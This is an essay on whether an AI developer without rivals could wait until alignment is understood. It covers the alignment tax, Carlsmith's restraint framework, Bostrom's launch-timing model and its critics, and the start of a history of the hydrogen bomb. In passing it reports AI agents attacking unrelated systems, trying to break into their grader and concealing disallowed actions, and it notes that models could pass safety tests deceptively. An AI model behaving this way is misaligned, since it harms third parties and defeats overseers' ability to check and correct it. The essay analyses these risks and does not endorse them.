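# Staying Safe by Holding Back: Can an AI Developer Without Rivals Wait Until Alignment Is Understood?

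## The argument: safety by waiting, for a developer with no rivals

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when it could do otherwise unobserved. An AI that misreads a chart and reports the wrong figure has made a mistake, but one that reads the chart correctly and reports a different figure because its training rewarded pleasing answers is misaligned. In *Current work in AI alignment*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2020) likewise distinguished what a system tries to do from how well it does it. He argued that competence might improve with time, while the problem of intent would probably persist however sophisticated the systems became.

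The problem is hard because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. They adjust billions of numbers in a neural network, called weights, until its outputs score well. The score reflects what people or other programs can check, so training favours behaviour that looks right to the checker, and the developer has to infer what produces that behaviour. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in Google DeepMind's plan *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of an AI that knows its confident answers are wrong, though they survive human scrutiny. They expect supervision to become harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, especially when the system works at machine speed, so they rely on AI to help supervise.

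By late 2026 people at the leading companies said openly that they did not fully understand their own systems. Pachocki (2026), writing as chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand" in *An Alien Mind*. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, studies what happens inside neural networks and had long aimed to explain it completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on December 3 that the team had turned to work likely to help safety within 18 months. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had described a similar turn at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Part of the reason is that an easier method, reading the reasoning that models write down, is becoming less useful. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models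 at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that the less of its thinking a model writes down, the more urgent it becomes to improve and deploy tools that inspect its internal activity directly. Meanwhile AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions their developers had disallowed. All of this concerns existing systems, but Shah and colleagues left the novel risks of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, to future research.

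### The alignment tax

Even if someone finds a way to align a system, building an aligned system will probably take more money or time than building an unaligned one, or the result will perform worse. This difference is called the alignment tax, and EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry gives "safety tax" as another name. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

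Competitors matter to the argument because they can make even a modest delay hard to accept. For example, a developer with a fixed stock of chips plans a 100-day training run. Its researchers know a method that makes the resulting model reliably do what they intend, but the method needs 30% more computing power, which extends the run to 130 days. If a competitor is two weeks behind, using the method means finishing second, so the developer may decide against it. If the nearest competitor is two years behind, the developer can wait the extra month, pay for the electricity and have its aligned model without losing its lead.

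Now suppose that nobody knows how to align the system. The *alignment tax* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, calls this end of the scale "Max Tax": aligning the system would remove all of its performance, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and no system. Money doesn't help in this case, and neither does a two-year lead if the developer spends it looking for a solution to buy. The only safe option left is to go without the system.

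Christiano distinguished between finding the will to pay the alignment tax and reducing it through research. When the tax is too high to pay, the two become one policy, in which the developer goes without the system while researchers try to make the tax payable.

In the awkward case in between, a method seems to work but the developer cannot check. The developer accepts the 30% penalty and the model passes every test. But a model that had merely learned what the tests look for would have produced the same results, so the developer does not know which end of the scale it is on.

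### The reply from restraint

Restraint, which means deliberately not doing what one could do with AI, is one reply to the alignment problem. A system that nobody builds or runs cannot harm anyone, so a developer that does not know how to align a more capable system can choose not to build it. In a race, a developer that holds back loses customers and military advantage to its rivals, and its restraint may also be futile because a rival builds the dangerous system anyway. A developer without rivals faces neither problem. It can keep studying the systems it has, move up one level when it has learned how to make the next level safe, and then stop and study again. It does not need to know in advance how to align a superintelligence, as long as it notices that it does not know and holds back.

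*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the clearest account of the mechanism. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, assigns every developer a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three "security factors" help a developer do this. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation tracks the frontier and the range and forecasts how the next step would change them. Capability restraint holds the frontier back when it would otherwise leave the range.

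He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave partly covered in toxic slime, which releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and they can stand still until they have melted the patch ahead (restraint). Restraint gives a developer time to make safety progress and evaluate risk, but it cannot replace either, because standing still does not melt the slime and explorers who cannot see it do not know when to stop.

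A developer that stopped for good would avoid losing control of more advanced AI, but people would give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith calls this kind of outcome "costly non-failure". He would accept it if necessary, but he wants both safety and those benefits, so his version of restraint has to end or at least loosen. In a 2026 essay in the same series, he warns against imagining one long pause in which researchers solve alignment once and for all. He prefers a standing rule that applies again at each level of capability, with a way to stop development ("red-lighting") and a way to approve the next step ("green-lighting").

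### Three places to stop

A developer can hold back at three points, and each leaves something exposed.

Scaling means making models more capable with more computing power, more data or better training methods. A developer that declines to scale never creates the dangerous system, so nobody can steal it and it cannot act. But the developer's existing models remain, with any misalignment they have, and so does its knowledge. If it stops large training runs while its researchers keep improving their methods and its suppliers keep making chips, the pause builds up an overhang of unused capability that someone can release suddenly when the pause ends.

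**Not releasing.** The developer builds the model but keeps it inside the company, so criminals cannot rent it and customers cannot deploy it carelessly. But thieves can copy its weights, and the company's own staff still test and use it. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report of October 9, 2026 on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a more serious case, which he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over much of the internet.

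Withholding a model from release also doesn't stop its developer from using it to build the next one. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This recursive self-improvement happens inside the companies and doesn't require a release, so a developer with no competitors could keep every model internal and still lose control of the pace of progress.

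**Not granting autonomy.** An AI without autonomy needs a person's approval for each action in a series. This would stop a swarm like the one Amodei describes, provided that the approvers pay attention. But an engineer who has to approve a thousand lines of code a minute, or a chemist who has to approve a synthesis that no chemist understands, can't meaningfully check the work, and would approve the misaligned answer that survives scrutiny in Shah and colleagues' example. Withholding autonomy also makes an AI considerably less useful. In 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed renouncing systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith expects this to sacrifice more than Aguirre hopes.

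A cautious developer can use all three together, but their gaps overlap. For example, neither halting scaling nor refusing to release models prevents internal use of existing ones.

### Who has argued for it

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed much of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that projects in a race are tempted to put speed before safety, and that the temptation grows as the race gets closer. Collaboration reduces the haste and leaves more resources for safety. He also described a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which would have nobody to race against.

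For a decade, mostly philosophers and a small circle of researchers discussed this argument. In 2026 people inside the companies took up parts of it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as an agreement between laboratories that would require safeguards before each increase in capability.

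None of these people proposes to stop until alignment is understood. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for a slower pace. He gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Only the worry about authoritarian states depends on rivals. A developer without rivals would still have to weigh the lost benefits and decide whether it believed it could build safely.

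In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice. But he thinks Amodei asserts without argument that operational excellence and moderate caution can bring the risks down to an acceptable level. Someone who shares Mowshowitz's doubt has more reason to want a developer that can wait for years.

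### How a developer could come to have no rivals

The simplest route to safety by waiting is a long lead. A lead is the time a developer could pause before the next one caught up, and Carlsmith calls spending it on safety "burning a lead". He contrasts this with "dropping out of the race", which means slowing or stopping even though the developer will fall behind. A developer might drop out because it judges the risks too high, or because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity even if another will do it anyway. It can still publish safety research for everyone to use, and can even put more of its resources into that research, but the developers that stay in the race continue to create the risk. The argument for safety by waiting is about burning a lead, so it applies only while the lead lasts.

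Leads in 2026 were short. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Trying to lengthen the lead can backfire, because if every developer speeds up to build a lead it can use up later, nobody gains much of a margin and all reach the dangerous levels sooner.

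Rivals can also merge, pooling their staff, chips and secrets in one project. Some treaty drafts would authorise only one such project in the world. Or rivals can stay separate and agree to be bound by a national law covering all companies or a treaty between states. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about national law, since governments already require aircraft makers to show that their planes are safe, though governments build no planes themselves. Hostile states have no such neutral authority over them, and he regards this as the hardest case.

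Carlsmith uses a simple example to dispute the common assumption that holding back is hopeless because the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if one's own country builds it first and 60% if the rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual chance is 10%. Extinction has a value of 0, a future led by one's own country has a value of 1, and a future led by the rival has a value of *v*, between 0 and 1.

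If the rival rushes, beating it to the goal is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.4*v*, so rushing is better. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5, while holding back as well is worth 0.9 times the value of a future that the two countries share. If that shared future is valued halfway between one the country leads and one its rival leads, at (1 + *v*)/2, holding back is better whenever *v* is more than about 0.11. A country would then break a mutual halt only if it thought a future led by its rival was barely better than extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side does best by doing what the other does, so its choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do.

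The result depends on the numbers and on both sides believing them. Carlsmith points out that a government which thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless of what others do, and will not want an agreement.

The remaining route is dominance, in which one country or coalition becomes strong enough to stop everyone else by controlling the supply of chips, by sabotage or by the threat of force. This does not require trust, but it concentrates power in that country or coalition.

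### Four conditions

Whichever route a developer takes, waiting keeps it safe only if four things are true:

1. The restraint holds within the developer and its government.
2. Nobody outside catches up.
3. The time produces understanding.
4. The developer can tell when it understands enough.

The argument works only if the restraint lasts, and a lack of competitors does not remove the wish to go ahead. Investors want revenue, sick people want cures, and generals may want the system even if no enemy has one. Critics who call restraint unstable worry that someone inside the arrangement, perhaps a new chief executive, a new president or a treaty partner with second thoughts, will find a reason to end it, even if it was made sincerely.

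The objection that capability leaks concerns how others could catch up. A thief can copy the weights, and a researcher who changes jobs takes ideas along. A project hidden from the parties to an agreement can use chips that inspectors missed. The most important route is algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If the leader stood still, a pursuer with a small fraction of its chips could catch up within a few years. Carlsmith finds algorithmic progress much harder to police than chips. A large data centre is visible and draws a great deal of power, while a better training method may fit in a notebook, though finding one still takes experiments that need chips.

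How much researchers learn by waiting depends on what they study. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right about 2023, a developer that stops too early will spend the wait studying models too weak to teach it much about aligning dangerous ones. Shah and colleagues assume, as any step-by-step plan must, that capabilities do not jump suddenly, so that lessons from one level still apply at the next.

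People also disagree about who should do the alignment research. Carlsmith hopes AI systems will do it, because human researchers are few and slow. The developer would then have to keep fairly capable models running during the pause, which exposes it to the risks of using them internally. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. This choice largely determines how long the developer must wait, and so how much strain the wait puts on everything else.

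To know when the wait is over, the developer needs an exit condition, a statement of what must be shown before it lifts a restraint. If the condition is too weak, the developer goes ahead based on tests that a misaligned model can pass. Lindsey's finding that models do more of their thinking without writing it down makes such tests harder to trust. If the condition is too strict, it is never met. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could come during the wait, and delay also harms people alive now.

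The third standard objection, political exhaustion, holds that no society will tolerate waiting indefinitely while cures and wealth seem within reach. The objection is about whether the restraint will last, but it also implies a deadline for the research. Voters who accept a two-year pause may refuse a twenty-year one, and a developer that cannot say what it is waiting for will find it hard to ask them for even a third year.

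## Bostrom's model of when to launch

A developer without rivals can wait without being overtaken, but people keep dying while it waits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tried to work out how long a wait is justified despite those deaths. The paper starts from the 170,000 people who die every day and the hope that an aligned superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to a dangerous operation that a heart patient needs, where other writers had compared it to Russian roulette. The patient may do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but their heart could fail at any time before the operation.

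Bostrom's model contains no competitors. He assumes that someone can choose the launch date, though he concedes that nobody fully controls it. A developer without rivals comes closest, so the model in effect describes what such a developer should do if it cared only about people now alive. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and "arcane" matters such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. He uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for much of the paper and does not distinguish it sharply from superintelligence.

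### Now or never

The simplest version offers two choices, launching immediately or never launching. Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today at 40 years. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which works out at roughly 1,400 years of life. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

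(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

In the general form, m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch, while q0 and q1 weight the quality of life before and after. Launching now gives living people more quality-adjusted years when

x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. The limit depends much more on how many years a successful launch adds. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years of life only to 60, the limit would drop to 33% if the quality of life stayed the same and 67% if it doubled.

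When a commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* read the 97% as a risk worth taking, Bostrom replied that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading, because the inequality shows only when life expectancy goes up. Among other things, it ignores how much people dislike gambling with their lives. The paper notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

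### Adding time

A developer that can wait has more than two choices, because the risk of launching may fall while researchers work on safety. Bostrom assumes that each year of work removes the same fraction g of the remaining risk. After t years a starting risk p0 has become p0·e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). The average person can then expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1

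The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch, the chance that it succeeds and the 1,400 years that follow. The total is greatest at

t = (1/r) · ln( p0 · (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) )

and if that comes out negative, the best time to launch is now.

A cruder version, offered here only as an illustration, makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that all that matters is the chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch. People die at a rate m, and the risk falls as p0·e^(−kt). When the risk stands at p, a further year of waiting costs a fraction m of people their lives, and with them the 1 − p chance of success they would have had. In return the risk drops by about k·p. Waiting pays as long as k·p is greater than m·(1 − p), so the developer should launch when the risk has come down to

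p = m / (m + k)

This example uses a starting risk of 50% and Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40 a year, so m = 0.025. If k = 0.25, research removes about 22% of the remaining risk each year, and the threshold is 0.025/0.275, or about 9%. The risk takes about 7 years to fall that far, and waiting raises a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50% to about 77%. If k = 0.02, the threshold is about 56%. The starting risk is already below that, so the developer should launch at once, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone. Halving the risk first would take 35 years, and more than half of today's people would die in that time.

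The best time to launch therefore depends on k, the rate at which waiting produces understanding. A developer that knows how to align its system and lacks only money or computing power faces a short wait with a known end. A developer that lacks the knowledge has to guess k, and research on an unsolved problem provides little evidence for the guess. In the model, a developer that learns nothing by waiting should launch immediately, or never if the risk is above 97%. With a starting risk of 50% and this death rate, the best wait is at most about nine years for any k. It is longest when k is about 0.08 and shorter when k is higher or lower.

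A developer can raise k by putting more people, computing power and AI systems to work on alignment. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of a ten-year slowdown, safety effort also matters more than time. Amodei has described how Anthropic would use the time gained from its slowdown.

The full formula gives these waits for a range of starting risks:

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
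|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

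Bostrom printed 14.3 years for a 95% risk and 1% progress. A commenter found the typo, and the formula does give 31.4.

Another commenter thought that the results depended on the 1,400-year figure, and that using a million years would have made launching now the best choice in nearly every case. But under the formula, with a 50% risk and 10% progress, even an infinitely long life after a successful launch shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to about 9.1. Bostrom replied that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, and that even billion-year lifespans would not make his fuller models favour an immediate launch in every case.

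### How much the far future counts

The fuller models change what a year of life is worth. First Bostrom discounts future years by 3% for each year of distance, because people care less about what is far off. At that rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, against 18 for an ordinary remaining lifetime. In the now-or-never choice, this alone lowers the highest tolerable risk from 97% to about 44%. Next he supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. Finally he adds risk aversion, using a curve that health economists have fitted to people's choices about length of life. For a starting risk of 50%, the results are:

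| Share of risk removed each year | Life-years only | With 3% discount | Life also twice as good | Risk aversion as well | Risk at launch in that last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Launch now | 50% |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142.3 years | Launch now | 1.9 years | 49.9% |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
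| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3% |

When research goes fast, the developer's values hardly affect the best launch date. When it goes slowly, the best plan ranges from launching today to waiting 142 years, depending on how the developer weighs distant years against near ones, which alignment research cannot settle. The last column also falls far short of waiting until alignment is understood. Even a cautious developer whose researchers remove a tenth of the risk every year launches with about a one in five chance of catastrophe, because by then waiting another year would lose more lives to ordinary deaths than it would save.

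### Studying the finished system

Bostrom doubts that safety research will proceed at a steady pace. Until the dangerous system exists, researchers can study only its weaker precursors, without knowing which methods will carry over to it. Once it exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up the work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". It runs out as researchers solve the easier problems.

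He therefore splits the timeline in two. Phase 1 lasts until the system is ready to deploy, and phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch. In phase 2, researchers remove risk at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year from then on. At these rates, the risk halves within about 1.3 years and falls to between 31% and 40% of its original level after another five years.

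The table below gives the best pause for several cases, counted from the day the system is ready. The starting risk is the risk of launching today. In rows where the system is not ready yet, phase 1 research removes 10% of the risk each year until it is.

| When the system is ready | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, with 5% progress in the five-year stretch | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
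| Now, with 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years, with 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| In 10 years, with 10% | None | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years, with 10% | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years keep coming up because each ends when one of Bostrom's stages ends and progress slows. The best pause is often months to a few years because he assumed that fast progress would last that long. He gives reasons for that schedule but no measurements. The risk remaining at launch is also high. In the first row, a developer who starts with a 50% risk launches after 1.3 years with about a 26% chance of catastrophe, and one who starts with a 99% risk launches after 6.3 years with about a 40% chance.

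If the developer can choose both when to build the system and when to launch it, it often does best to build it quickly. For example, if the system would otherwise arrive in 20 years and the risk today is 50%, the best plan (on the 10% schedule) is to build it as soon as possible and launch after about four years of study. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This result favours delaying release over delaying scaling, and it fits Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too early.

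But the model has a large gap, because it assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch. Under that assumption, building the system and keeping it in the laboratory for four years adds no danger. In practice, an unreleased system can still be stolen or used internally. If a misaligned system can do serious damage before launch, the risk grows with the length of the pause, and building the system quickly looks much less attractive. Bostrom grants that there may be no single moment of launch, though he expects his conclusions to carry over to a more gradual process.

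The death rate can also change during the pause. In the first row of the table, with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. It lengthens to 18 years if the yearly death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 once the system exists, and to almost 34 years if the developer also discounts the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. It shrinks to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles. Bostrom thinks the death rate is more likely to rise than fall, because near-superintelligent systems could spread bioweapons or bring on a war quickly, while new medicines need years of trials.

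Bostrom estimates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence at a smaller risk of death than ten years of waiting carries now. One commenter objected that he treats slower ageing as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The objection matters for a developer without rivals, which could use its existing, weaker systems for medical research and so reduce the risk of death during its own wait. Bostrom agreed with commenters that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving bodies for later revival, would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline.

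### Tests that tell terrible from tolerable

In another version of the model, Bostrom assumes the developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is. When the system first exists, its true risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, which the developer considers equally likely. Each time safety work has removed another 20% of the risk, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The developer then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, and decides whether to launch or keep working.

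Such tests can identify a very dangerous system. A system with a 95% risk fails 19 times out of 20, so a pass is strong evidence that the risk is lower. The tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems with those risks pass 90% and 80% of the time, so a pass barely changes the odds between them. The developer also gets few attempts, since on the slower schedule safety work triggers only about four tests in the first 6.3 years.

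With tests, the developer follows a rule instead of fixing a date in advance: launch early after a run of passes, keep waiting after failures. On the slower schedule, with the system ready now, the average wait ranges from 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1% to 8.9 years if it was 99%. Testing on this schedule lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years under the best fixed pause to about 5 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the five-year stretch is 10% a year, testing instead shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing improves the expected outcome by less than 4% in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios. He attributes this partly to modeling the tests as infrequent and insensitive.

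An advantage of the rule as an exit condition is that it responds to evidence, but it assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. If a dangerous model had learned to pass the tests, that assumption would be false, and the developer would treat each pass as a reason to launch sooner. Bostrom adds that tests are of little use unless the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

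### How a pause can do harm

These calculations count the deaths that a delay allows. Bostrom also lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

Some of these risks arise only if there are rivals. Work may continue underground, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. Parties to a treaty may cheat through covert projects, or accuse one another of cheating until a conflict starts. The campaign for a pause may draw attention to the strategic importance of AI and intensify the competition. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less democratic oversight.

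Other risks come from the politics of pausing. If a pause comes too early, people conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If warnings go unheeded and nothing terrible happens, the people who gave them lose credibility. Badly designed rules can produce paperwork that crowds out safety work. Some campaigners may turn violent, attitudes may polarise, and AI companies may become defensive and sideline safety researchers. A pause might also cause a recession that makes people see the world as a fight over fixed resources.

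The remaining four would also apply to a developer without rivals. The world is exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could have reduced. Enforcing the pause may require a control apparatus that pushes society towards totalitarianism. An overhang may build up, in the extreme case until someone can run a dangerous model on consumer hardware. And a pause that politicians presented as brief may become a permanent ban.

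Having no rivals increases the danger of repeated delay. Bostrom compares the decision-maker to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge think "not today", and they think the same at the next date. This can happen even if each of them is consistent, because if the people with influence are never very old or very sick, waiting another few decades always suits them. Competition would normally cut such delay short, he writes, but it cannot do so where one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing. His launch rule would not itself cause repeated delay, because its threshold stays fixed while the risk falls towards it. The delay would come from people who keep finding reasons not to apply the rule.

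For this reason he finds it relatively attractive for a leader to pause and use up its own lead. Such a pause needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, and a tightly enforced worldwide ban leaves no place where development could resume. On this view, safety by waiting is possible because no one else can end the wait, but this is also one of the hazards of waiting.

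### Fewer deaths, more people to count

Carlsmith accepts the basic trade-off but uses different numbers. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which comes to about 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, he calculates, another year of delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The required reduction is near the low end if the goal is the survival of civilisation, and near the high end if the goal is to protect people now alive. He thinks researchers could achieve this quite easily for at least some years, though perhaps not for decades.

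His death rate is less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%, even though Bostrom's own 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year. The gap arises because Bostrom spreads 40 years of remaining life evenly, as if a child and a 90-year-old were equally likely to die next year. Taken literally, his rate would kill 200 million people in the first year. It overstates the cost of a short wait. A constant 0.75% has the opposite fault over a long one, because today's young people grow old. Putting both men's figures into the simplified rule, again with a starting risk of 50%, shows how much hangs on them:

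| Yearly loss while waiting | Wait if k = 0.25 | Wait if k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 7 years | Launch now |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith's death rate) | 11 years | 30 years |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith's other existential risks) | 19 years | 118 years |

Thirty years is too long, for the reason just given, but the corrected model no longer supports launching immediately when the risk is 50%. The break-even figures also explain why Carlsmith nonetheless objects to very strict standards for ending a pause. With k = 0.02, a year of waiting lowers a 50% risk by one percentage point but a 5% risk by only a tenth of a point, which is barely enough to justify waiting even on the civilisational view.

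Most of the objections concern whose lives the model should count. Carlsmith calls ignoring future people in this context "a morally glaring omission". Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk and we gave weight to everyone who might ever live. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic timing model for a population willing to give up 10% of its life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moved from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by the formula the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. Every launch in the table moved back by at least four years. This small concession to future people lengthens the wait more than most of the refinements in the paper do.

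The mathematician Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, but in *Full speed ahead!* he calls Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He objects that it considers only living people, and that it measures their well-being while ignoring most of what they want. He suggests that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, an argument in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. In his view, readers will conclude that humanity should hurry, while Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies.

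Bostrom gave much the same answer to Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who raised a similar objection in the comments. He treats the interests of living people as one consideration in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views each get some weight, rather than as decisive, and thinks it useful to learn what they would imply. To another critic he replied that governments behave more as if they served existing citizens than as if they served all possible future people. That is a fair description of most budgets, but it doesn't show that voters would be indifferent to extinction once everyone now alive had been provided for, as the model assumes.

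In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that the now-or-never inequality would then equally justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. For anyone who cares about the future, the commenter added, this would be better than a 97% risk of extinction, since the survivors could have children. Bostrom's reply drew on values that the inequality leaves out. He said that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the plan would leave the survivors and the dead with grossly unequal lives.

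Häggström also demands consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a developer should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before it launches. Bostrom's own analysis strengthens the case for this. By his account, the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, so whoever picks the date favours some people's interests over others', and a developer without rivals would pick it for everyone. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that one can analyse the options without deciding who ought to choose among them. He added that the real decision will probably come out of processes that are neither morally ideal nor especially legitimate.

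## The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1945–1950

President Harry Truman decided to build the hydrogen bomb in a seven-minute meeting, after a small group of officials and scientists had argued in secret for about four months. Bostrom expects decisions about superintelligence to be made in a similarly flawed way. The hydrogen bomb is also a rare case in which the country leading in a dangerous technology seriously considered not taking the next step.

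### Four years alone

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and for four years nobody else had one. The physicist Herbert York wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most American atomic scientists expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to catch up. Intelligence officials expected a longer monopoly. The first Soviet test came on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after the American one, as the scientists had expected. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, complained to Truman that year that American and British intelligence had missed the date by three years.

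The United States spent this lead making and improving fission bombs, which get their energy from splitting heavy atoms, rather than waiting. Work on the hydrogen bomb, which fuses light atoms and was then called the Super, went slowly only because it had low priority. According to McMahon, the weapons programme drawn up in 1948 aimed for a Super by about 1958, and nobody in authority objected.

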